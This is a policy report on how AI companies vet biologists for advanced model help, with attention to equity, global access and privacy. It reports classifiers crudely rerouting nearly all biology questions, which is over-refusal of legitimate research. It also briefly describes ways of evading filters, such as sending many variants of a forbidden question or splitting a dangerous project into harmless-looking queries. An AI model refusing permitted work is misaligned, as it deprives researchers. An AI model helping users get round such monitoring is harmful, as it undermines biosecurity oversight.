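# Privacy, equity and global-access objections to identity checks for AI biology help

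## How AI companies check who gets advanced biology help, and why

AI models can answer research questions in biology, plan experiments, design proteins and analyse data. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, reserve their models' strongest biology help for people and organisations they have vetted. Vetting starts with an identity check, usually based on a government document and sometimes a matching selfie. The check often also covers where the person works and what the work is for. Critics object that these checks burden scientists in poorer countries and those without a recognised institution most, expose personal data and unpublished research, and let a few companies decide who may do advanced biology. Many specialists in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the misuse of biology, still want the checks.

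### From a question to a fallback

Fable is Anthropic's strongest line of generally available models. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags risky requests, screens the biology questions users send to it. Fable answers a question if the classifier doesn't flag it. Flagged questions go to Opus 5, a capable model with weaker biology, which answers instead. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic trains the classifier on data built from a written set of rules. The rules prohibit plainly harmful requests and dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results or methods could also cause harm. Anthropic adds a safety margin of questions that are very probably harmless but close to what the rules prohibit.

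When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the blocked area covered almost all of biology. Anthropic deliberately used a crude classifier so that it could release the model to everyone else at once, rather than wait weeks or months for a more precise one. This choice hurt biologists. The trade site pharmaphorum, in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions.

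On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The change helped patients asking about lab results, students, and clinicians. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure is therefore very weak evidence about access for working scientists. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, tied the same figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and confirmed that research and development questions in the life sciences would still go to Opus models.

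A scientist who needs more help has to apply for trusted access, a company programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from everyone else. At Anthropic, these users get Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable, with the same knowledge but some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes this arrangement, which began with the June launch and still holds for the current 5.2 versions.

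It is hard to say how much a biologist loses without that access. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to outside laboratories. Nearly half of them worked across 12 targets, a large gain over the 10 to 15% typical for the field. But on a later binder-design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. Anthropic ran Opus with its safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so the safeguards may matter more than the choice of model for this kind of work.

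### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI runs several routes side by side. The broadest is a tier for biology work on its mainline models, and the conditions appear in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. An applicant must supply:

- a verifiable identity
- a verifiable organisational affiliation
- proof of authority to apply for the organisation or its proposed users
- a biology research purpose consistent with the institution's mission

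OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time after. Approved uses range from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory work and supervised teaching, but they must be "institutionally authorized" and match what the application described.

The contract adds duties that are easier for larger organisations to meet. The form lists misconduct policies with reporting channels, controls against insider threats (with background checks "where appropriate"), and a named person who monitors use of the programme. The applicant ticks what applies and warrants that it is true. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims arising from use that breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A pharmaceutical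 company already has most of this in place, but a four-person laboratory probably does not.

OpenAI has a separate application process for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* offered the model to "qualified customers", which at launch in April 2026 meant enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the first users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the equipment supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the non-profit Allen Institute.

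OpenAI lifted the US limit on 11 September 2026, when it ended the preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). To be eligible, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have strong governance and safety oversight, and use enterprise-grade security. An organisation without an enterprise account can use a workspace that OpenAI manages.

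The same announcement compares GPT-Rosalind, the specialised model, with GPT-5.5, the general model of the time. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% to GPT-5.5's 25.1% on OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test, 21.6% to 20.4% on genomics, and 63.2% to 55.8% on real laboratory protocols. The first two margins are modest. OpenAI also gives all users of Codex, its coding agent, the research plugins that connect a model to scientific tools and data. However, such scores don't account for refusals, which are a further obstacle for general users.

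OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme gives select institutions fuller answers in dual-use areas. It is the narrowest route, because an institution needs an existing service agreement and must ask its account representative for the application form.

OpenAI currently accepts applications from organisations, and individuals can apply only on an organisation's behalf. This is institutional vouching, in which access depends on a university or other body answering for the researcher. Researchers without an affiliation therefore cannot apply. Organisations can in principle apply for GPT-Rosalind from any country, and the form for the mainline tier contains no list of countries.

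### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic came to trusted access for biology later. In late August 2026 it announced discounted plans and research credits in *Expanding support for scientists*. The discounted team plan required a principal investigator, or someone of equivalent rank, at an academic or non-profit research institution. Any researcher could apply for credits of up to $50,000 per project. Neither offer gave access to the strongest biology capabilities. Researchers in biology and chemistry stayed on Opus-class models while the company set up an access scheme with the US government.

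Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program in September. It covers Mythos and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards more permissive of professional research. All other safeguards stay on. Anthropic wrote that it had developed the programme and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. At that point, only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1, and the company was coordinating with the government on extending access to more partners in the US and abroad. Government export controls had already forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 for part of the summer.

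Anthropic has since loosened this position, though it is unclear by how much. When it released Mythos 5.2 in November, it invited life sciences researchers to apply through the programme and dropped the sentence about US organisations. It did not replace that sentence with a list of eligible or excluded countries, so a scientist in Kenya or Bangladesh cannot tell from the invitation whether an application has any chance.

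The rules for individuals are similarly vague. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as meant for "vetted individuals and organizations", which is broader wording than OpenAI's. In its later announcement, it referred to life scientists applying but to vetted organisations holding the access. The wording allows individuals to apply, but Anthropic has not said in either announcement whether someone without an institution can be approved.

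### The biosecurity case for knowing the user

The argument for these checks begins with the difficulty of telling good requests from bad ones. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose development required scientists to isolate toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with work like this can read the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker, and a capable attacker will word it to look legitimate.

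A classifier that sees only the conversation must either help both legitimate and illegitimate users or block both, and Anthropic chose to block both with Fable 5. Knowing who the user is makes it possible to help one and block the other. OpenAI says the purpose is to distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. On this view, an identity check widens access, because the realistic alternative is the June default, under which nobody got the help. Supporters compare the checks to know-your-customer rules, which require banks to verify their clients and watch for suspicious activity. Matching the checks on users to the risk of the tool they want is called managed access, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, has developed a framework for it.

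The check supplements the other safeguards. Even for institutions in its special access programme, OpenAI monitors for abuse and blocks answers associated with weapons.

The question of who should have access also applies to biological AI tools other than chatbots, such as those built for protein design. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive data used to train AI systems, amid warnings that models trained on biological data could help someone design dangerous pathogens.

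Blocking this help by default is justified only if the models are dangerous enough. Anthropic says they are, because its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. The company also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But identity checks are poorly suited to stopping a state programme, which can put a real institute, real scientists and a plausible purpose on an application form. The checks are far more effective against lone individuals or small groups with no scientific standing, so the case for them depends largely on whether the models can help such people.

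### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test, a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models beforehand. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the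 trial measured what the models could do for a novice without that layer of protection.

The AI models did not help much. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with AI was somewhat more successful at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any one AI model.

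This result does not prove that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks in one statistical model estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a harmful effect on performance and a benefit large enough to worry biosecurity specialists. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The most defensible reading is that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners a small benefit, and that a very large one is unlikely.

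One popular explanation for the small benefit was tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that comes only from practice and that a chatbot can't put into words. If that were the whole explanation, better models would change little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by a team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, tested this explanation against the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. It looked closely at one task, assembling DNA, which starts with choosing the parts, a step that can be done entirely on a computer.

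The notebooks showed that many of the 56 people in the AI group credited with requesting the right parts had also ordered wrong ones, and then used those at the bench. The original analysis had missed this, and because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, it made poor bench skills seem to be the problem. By the new count, 33 people used the right parts, and only 29 of those also chose a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% implied by the old count. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the people who went wrong at the computer might have failed at the bench too. Still, a fair share of the failures came from bad advice from the models, which developers can fix.

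Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that older models made. The older models also handled badly written questions, the kind a novice asks, much worse. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong parts and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right. They compared only the quality of the advice, and good advice doesn't guarantee that someone can complete the experiment. They expect that a new trial with current models could find greater uplift.

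Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 through expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful help), automated tests and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. None of this testing involved beginners doing laboratory work. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but short of the next risk tier in the company's safety policy, and it kept the same restrictions on research biology.

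## The burden on researchers in poorer countries and outside recognised institutions

Companies judge applicants by things that rich institutions tend to have, such as an official email domain, a biosafety office and a legal department that can sign contracts. A scientist without them may be just as honest and competent but will struggle to prove it. The objection is strongest for infectious disease research. The laboratories nearest to a new outbreak are often in lower-income countries, so the checks may block people who could do a lot of good with the help and still let through an attacker with a respectable employer.

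Some of the clearest statements of this objection come from people who want the checks. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) concede that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, "particularly in the Global South". Several of the specialists they interviewed asked for more flexible criteria. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local context, and representative bodies to oversee those decisions, according to Carter and Olsen in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, hosted the workshop with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa.

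Sarah Carter co-wrote both documents, so they are not fully independent, and neither measures how many honest researchers the checks turn away. Older complaints about unequal science, especially about who profits from virus samples and genetic data, are relevant here but are not evidence about AI checks.

### Four barriers

The most direct barrier is exclusion by country. Anthropic's rules for research credits exclude legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria and several Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. A scientist living in Sudan is therefore ineligible, whatever documents they provide. The list applies only to the credits, and most lower-income countries are not on it.

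The second barrier, the lack of an institution that the company recognises, can affect far more countries. It can matter even where the rules seem open to everyone. Anthropic says any researcher may apply for credits, but one of its help pages lists the team's credentials, "attached to a research institution", among the criteria for assessing applications.

Biosafety paperwork is a separate barrier, because even a well-known university may lack it. OpenAI weighs biosafety and security controls before admitting an institution to its special access programme. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) suggests that companies look for an institutional biosafety committee or US federal research funding. Asking for oversight is reasonable when someone works with dangerous pathogens, but US funding is a much worse test because a careful laboratory abroad may never have had any.

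The last barrier is cost or delay. OpenAI's contract needs a legal review, which a small institute may have to pay for, and the published terms set no deadline for OpenAI's decision. Anthropic may also disqualify a winner of free credits who does not reply within five business days.

### Two invented applicants

The two researchers described here are invented, but the conditions they face are real. One is a virologist who leads a small group at a public university in a lower-income country that is on no exclusion list, and studies a fever that circulates there. The other is an unaffiliated researcher who left a university job two years ago and now publishes on virus evolution from home, using public data.

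| Route | Virologist | Unaffiliated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fable subscription | Virology research questions go to an Opus model | The same |
| OpenAI's tier for biology work | Stalls until someone with authority signs for the university | Stops at proof of affiliation |
| GPT-Rosalind | Stops if the university cannot show strong governance and enterprise-grade security | Stops, because only organisations can apply |
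| OpenAI's special access programme | Stops unless the university already has a service agreement | Stops for lack of an institution |
| Anthropic's Mythos | Can apply, without knowing whether the country is eligible | Probably stops, because access is for "vetted organizations" |
| Anthropic's research credits | Can apply, but only for public models | Can apply for the same models, with weaker credentials |

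The virologist's trouble with the biology tier is that OpenAI requires the person who submits the form to declare that they have authority to sign and have obtained all internal approvals. A group leader usually can't commit a university to cover third-party claims, so the form may sit in an administrator's inbox for months without anyone refusing it.

### How a low error rate can hide the problem

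The numbers in this second example are also invented. Of 10,000 honest applicants, 8,000 have well-known institutions and 2,000 do not. Reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of the applicants with well-known institutions and 20% of the others:

- 8,000 × 2% = 160 wrong refusals
- 2,000 × 20% = 400 wrong refusals
- 560 ÷ 10,000 = 5.6% wrongly refused overall
- 400 ÷ 560 = 71% of the errors, borne by a fifth of the applicants

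A company could truthfully announce it had approved more than 94% of honest applicants. Halving both refusal rates would help everyone but leave the 71% share unchanged.

The error rate doesn't count people who never apply. Suppose half of the 2,000 read the conditions and give up. The company would then wrongly refuse 360 of 9,000 applications, or only 4%. Its error rate would look better, although the number of honest researchers without access would have risen from 560 to 1,360.

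The programme documents from OpenAI and Anthropic do not include refusal rates by country or type of institution, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger than the tenfold gap assumed here.

### Matching the check to the tool

One response to this burden is to ask for less proof when the risk is lower. Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four risk levels. They also set lighter checks for people who use a tool on its provider's servers than for people who download it, because the provider can monitor use and keep safeguards in place on its own servers.

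| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may use it on the provider's servers | Who may download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same users, if they have a reason |
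| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | The same users, if a specific project requires it |

An institutional email address is one way to show legitimacy, and membership of a relevant group is another. Users who need a reason for access face a firmer identity check, such as a video call or a government document. They must also show a link to the scientific community, and publications or conference talks are enough. Only the project check, which applies only to downloads of level 4 tools, relies heavily on institutions. Its evidence is grant documents, institutional support or a colleague who knows the plans.

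The unaffiliated researcher could therefore, in principle, use even a level 4 tool on its provider's servers. OpenAI also keeps its models on its own servers, yet it requires users to be affiliated with an organisation. The comparison is imperfect, because Carter and Butchello designed their framework for biological AI tools, whereas a chatbot can also coach someone through an experiment, and because they describe their checks as guidance. Still, an absolute requirement for an institution goes further than their framework, and OpenAI would need a specific reason to impose it.

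Carter and Butchello also argue that managed access can widen use. A poorly equipped laboratory gains little from the right to download a model it lacks the computers or expertise to run. A simple hosted version removes much of that difficulty. This is a good argument against assuming open release is automatically fairer. However, interviewees warned that such a platform would be expensive to run, and they thought some foreign scientists would find it difficult to use one run by the US government.

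Discretion is a harder problem for the framework, which calls for transparent and consistently applied criteria, while interviewees wanted flexibility and one wanted human judgement in place of purely automated checks. A person can recognise a good small institute that a database has missed, but can also bring prejudices to the decision. In the invented example, a second review that reversed half of the 400 wrong refusals would cut the overall error rate to 3.6%, but applicants without well-known institutions would still bear 56% of the errors. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews and a workshop with experts, so whether reviewers would use discretion well remains untested.

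Companies could also require identity checks on fewer topics. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 542 test questions to help developers restrict requests more precisely. They want models to refuse general users on 249 questions about the most dangerous topics, answer 149 on dual-use research only for verified scientists, and answer the remaining 144 for everyone. This would spare most biologists a check, but it would help the virologist less, because the restricted dual-use set includes detailed questions on measuring and engineering viruses, which may be part of the job.

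CEPI is applying tiered access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a planned AI platform to speed up vaccine development. Carter and Olsen write that the criteria should be clear, objective and set in advance, and that responsible users anywhere in the world should be able to get what they need, especially during outbreaks. That is the right aim, but technical development has only just begun. People who need the platform's full range will also have legal agreements and a close relationship with CEPI and its partners, which could favour laboratories already in that network.

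### Letting institutions vouch for outsiders

Feldman and colleagues instead make institutions central. A researcher applies through a university or other research body, which checks the person and the purpose. The company keeps a list of institutions it trusts and can demand more of them for riskier tools. It also monitors use, and people review suspicious activity before anyone loses access.

They allow a university to sponsor an independent researcher by applying on the researcher's behalf, provided it vets the work and takes responsibility for oversight. This would help someone with close collaborators and is more generous than a flat refusal.

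An institution that sponsors an outside researcher risks its own access if the researcher misuses the tool, and gains little if all goes well. Many universities would sensibly refuse. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal as a further sign of risk. This seems to me the weakest part of the proposal, since a university may refuse simply because it has no staff to supervise outsiders. Companies would also share lists of people and institutions that had lost access through misuse, so a researcher wrongly found to have misused one company's tool could be refused by all of them. The proposal leaves appeals to whoever implements it.

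Feldman and colleagues reply that people with no institution have little reason to use tools that can design pandemic agents, since most designs need laboratory testing before they are useful. I find this convincing for those tools, but much less so for the unaffiliated researcher's work on virus evolution, which needs no laboratory.

The proposal draws on banking rules, under which banks have sometimes dropped whole groups of customers, including money-transfer firms that serve poor countries, because checking them cost more than their business was worth. An AI company has a similar incentive to refuse an unfamiliar university rather than investigate it.

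### Free seats, weaker models

Anthropic has done more to reduce cost. Its discounted team plan offered 10,000 scientists around the world a year's subscription, with standard seats free and seats with five times the usage at $15 a month. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) also requires the laboratory to be in a supported region and provide a valid payment method. Each laboratory can have up to 25 seats, so 400 laboratories filling all their seats would use up the initial offer. After a year the subscription renews at the normal price unless the laboratory cancels.

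The virologist would probably qualify, but the unaffiliated researcher would not. Biologists stayed on Opus-class models, though, so the offer only lowered the price of help they could already get. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) announced partnerships with 20 scientific foundations, institutions and research groups "from around the world" to expand the credits programme. These partners could help Anthropic find good scientists it would otherwise overlook.

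### Scientists in unsupported regions

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most concrete evidence on exclusion by country. It describes five cases of biological research by people in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned their accounts. It called the people "working scientists", did not assert that they intended harm, and did not name their countries or institutions.

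Supporters of the checks can point to what some of these scientists were doing. One project, planned for a military research institute, involved altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Another concerned the adaptation of bird flu to mammals. Both projects could help people prepare for natural outbreaks but could also produce knowledge useful for a weapon. In two other cases, on venoms and toxins, the safety classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had built it mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic took these cases as a further reason to offer its strongest capabilities only through trusted access.

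Critics can point to the same account. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential, and a regional ban applies to all of them.

The cases also count against relying on institutional vouching. All five involved a credible institution, a grant application or a state-backed programme, all of which reviewers tend to reward. None involved an amateur working alone. A country ban would catch such cases but also exclude harmless researchers in the same countries, while an affiliation check might well approve them. Checking a project's purpose and watching how the user's work develops address the danger more directly than either.

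### Older disputes over biological data

Identity checks can also protect poorer countries. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, objecting that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. GISAID, a database for sharing virus sequences, opened the following year with terms meant to reassure countries like Indonesia. Users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. Carter and Butchello note that registration requires an institutional email address, so even this system can be awkward for an unaffiliated researcher.

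GISAID's later disputes with users show why decisions about accounts need an independent appeal. In March 2023 it suspended scientists who had analysed sequences from the Huanan market in Wuhan, which Chinese researchers had uploaded. GISAID said the scientists had broken its terms, which they denied, and it later restored their access. Other users complained to *Science* magazine that year about losing access.

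In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health adopted a much simpler rule, barring institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data, which include human genetic records. Applicants can easily tell whether they are barred, and reviewers have little room for favouritism. But a scientist at a barred institution cannot gain access by showing that the work is harmless. Most lower-income countries are not on the list, so copying the rule for AI would leave their scientists facing the other three barriers.

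Two campaign groups, the ETC Group and the Third World Network, dispute that open access is the fair alternative to identity checks. They argue that open databases let companies build products from the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in poorer countries without permission or payment, which they call digital biopiracy. Companies can also do this with AI, by training a model on those sequences and selling what it produces. A virologist in one of these countries could contribute sequences to a public database and then be refused access to a model trained on them. Opening the model to everyone would give the virologist access, but the country the data came from would still not be paid.

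## What identity checks do to researchers' privacy

A researcher who applies for trusted access gives the company three kinds of information. Identity data are the passport or driving licence and an image of the applicant's face. Professional data cover the employer, the project, its funding and its biosafety approvals. Research content is the researcher's prompts and the model's responses, which the company may keep for a time to check for misuse.

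Public complaints have mostly been about passports, but working scientists may care more about keeping their research private. A laboratory's website often lists its staff and grants, but not its unpublished sequences or promising drug targets, which a rival who learned of them could publish or patent first. Patients who let a hospital use their records may never have agreed to share them with an AI company. Some scientists also study things their government would rather they left alone, such as whether officials undercounted the deaths in an outbreak, and a log linking those questions to a verified legal name could put them in danger. Drug researchers have a commercial worry too, because Anthropic now runs its own biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

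### The Claude identity check

Some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, have to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company does not accept photocopies, scans, student cards, employee badges, temporary paper IDs, or digital IDs such as a driving licence on a phone. A scientist waiting for a replacement passport could easily fail the check.

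Persona Identities, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store the images itself. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps them, but does not say on the page how long that is.

The wording about Persona was the same in April and June 2026. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a line-by-line comparison of the two texts, shows a change only in how to appeal against a ban. A third version, undated but probably later because it also covers checks on organisations, places the contractual limits on unnamed "fraud prevention partners", where the earlier text named only Persona. It also drops the statement that Persona must delete data within limits Anthropic has set. The contract may well still include that duty, but applicants can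 no longer read about it on the page.

The earlier text is also slightly inconsistent. Anthropic promised to use the data only to confirm people's identities, but it allowed Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

It is unclear whether biologists have to go through this check. Anthropic applies it to "a few use cases" and does not mention biology. The closest comparison, Anthropic's trusted access programme for security specialists (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), directs applicants to the same identity check. The biology programme probably works similarly, but Anthropic does not mention a government document in its invitation to life scientists.

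OpenAI's form for biology access asks for more professional data. The institution must also tell OpenAI whenever an answer on the form stops being true, so the file grows over time. OpenAI's biology terms set no retention period, so the customer's main contract presumably determines how long OpenAI keeps the data.

### How long companies keep the research

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days by default. The rule, set out in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, applies to everyone who uses them, so a biologist can't avoid it by staying on Fable and skipping the vetting. Vetting adds a confirmed name and employer to go with these records.

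The log is kept because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Each attempt might look like a mistake or an oddity, but together they are easy to recognise. The same reasoning applies to someone who splits a dangerous biology project into harmless-looking questions.

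Automated systems scan the log. By default no Anthropic employee can read it. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after the systems flag it, and a tamper-proof record lists each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Anthropic describes these exceptions as rare, but they may be less rare for biologists, because routine virology work can resemble what the systems are designed to detect. Anthropic's account of the scientists it banned in unsupported regions shows that monitoring can extend to the content of research.

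The 30-day rule does not cover the Opus and Sonnet models, which are also part of Anthropic's biology programme. The cybersecurity programme requires retention on those models too, and by default lets people review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic could do the same in biology, but its published rule for Mythos does not establish whether it does.

Other companies monitor their users in similar ways. Google Cloud reserves the right to log prompts and answers from Google's frontier models, but only to keep their use safe and check that customers follow their agreements.

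### Tracking and breaches

When Anthropic introduced the identity check, some users feared that the company would store their data and use them for other purposes, which Anthropic denied, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cites the scholars Shoshana Zuboff, Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat for the broader argument that people who reveal their identity to a platform give it power over them that it can exploit commercially. This argument concerns online platforms in general and doesn't establish that an AI company has misused a biologist's data. But it does explain why a scientist might avoid asking a legitimate question that a company can connect to their name.

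Breaches are a more concrete danger. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders who attacked a customer-support contractor may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

The Claude check also leaves the images with an outside company, and Anthropic lists appeals among its reasons for opening them. Anthropic views the images on Persona's platform without copying them, which leaves fewer places from which they could be stolen. Persona encrypts the data, but encryption gives little protection against an intruder who logs in as an authorised employee. The Discord case shows that this kind of leak can happen at scale, but not how likely one is at Persona, whose main business is checking identities.

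The companies' promises address misuse better than theft. Anthropic says it does not train models on identity data or share them for marketing, and that its contracts restrict what its partners can do. It makes an exception for valid legal demands, which would most worry a scientist in conflict with a government. Anthropic also says it has never trained on enterprise customers' data without explicit permission and never will. That commitment is valuable to a drug company, but its wording does not cover an unaffiliated researcher with a personal subscription.

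### Storage in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic has gone furthest in protecting the research content of large customers, many of whom found the 30-day rule hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which the customer stores the log in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan the log for serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons, but they send any alert to the customer, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

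Keeping logs in the customer's own cloud would answer most of a pharmaceutical company's concerns about unpublished work, but it would do much less for a small laboratory. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud provider bills for storage and data traffic, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the customer has to staff the alert queue. The June retention policy still applies to subscribers without an enterprise plan, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The best privacy protection therefore goes to institutions that already find it easiest to get access.

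Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, it lets eligible enterprise customers use Fable with no data retention. The Mythos 5.2 exception mentions only cybersecurity customers who already had such an arrangement, so the 30-day rule probably applies to biologists approved for Mythos.

Customer-held storage also has a drawback for biosecurity. It works well if a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password is misusing the account, because the institution wants to know. If the institution itself is running the dangerous project, the alert goes to the people responsible. And a scientist whose employer dislikes a line of research may prefer that a stranger at Anthropic, rather than the employer, read the alert.

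### One vetting, several providers

Identity and professional data need a different remedy. A researcher who wants help from three companies may have to send each of them much the same file. With a portable credential, a signed digital proof of vetting, one review could serve all three. Chew (2026), in *Know Your Researcher Bio*, built a working prototype called KYR-Bio at a hackathon in April 2026. It works as follows:

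1. The researcher sends a reviewing body, called the issuer, proof of identity, a description of the work and supporting evidence.
2. A human reviewer decides which uses to approve, possibly fewer than the researcher requested.
3. The issuer writes those uses and an expiry date into a credential and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the credential.
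4. The researcher shows the credential to an AI company. The company replies with a fresh challenge that only the real holder should be able to answer, which makes a stolen copy useless on its own.
5. The company checks the signature, the issuer, the expiry date and the approved uses. It also checks that the issuer has not withdrawn the credential, using a list no more than five minutes old. It then applies its own rules and can still refuse.

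The company learns a pseudonym, the approved uses, a trust level and the technical results of the checks. The issuer keeps the passport, the evidence and the reviewer's notes.

Keeping a researcher's file with one issuer instead of several companies could lower the risk of a leak. As an invented example, suppose five companies each hold a copy and each has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If a single issuer holds the only copy and is just as secure, the chance is 1%. But an issuer with files on thousands of biologists would attract more attackers, and the benefit disappears if its risk of a breach rises about fivefold.

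Chew tested the prototype on eight invented applicants, including an independent researcher and a laboratory in the Global South with unusual evidence. The software handled these and 22 credential checks as intended. Chew cautions that the results don't show how well reviewers would judge real people. The tests also used a simulated answer to the challenge in step 4. The prototype makes the technical idea plausible, but it is still far from a service that a company could rely on.

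### Who can look behind the pseudonym

If someone with a credential does try to make a weapon, investigators will need to identify them. He et al. describe a system that could allow this, which Chinese state bodies built for AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf) and planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. It splits the identifying information between two government agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows the owner's verified identity but not which agent is theirs. The State Information Center knows which pseudonym goes with the agent but not who the owner is. The platforms the agent uses have neither piece of information. A legal authority can identify the owner only by compelling both agencies to cooperate.

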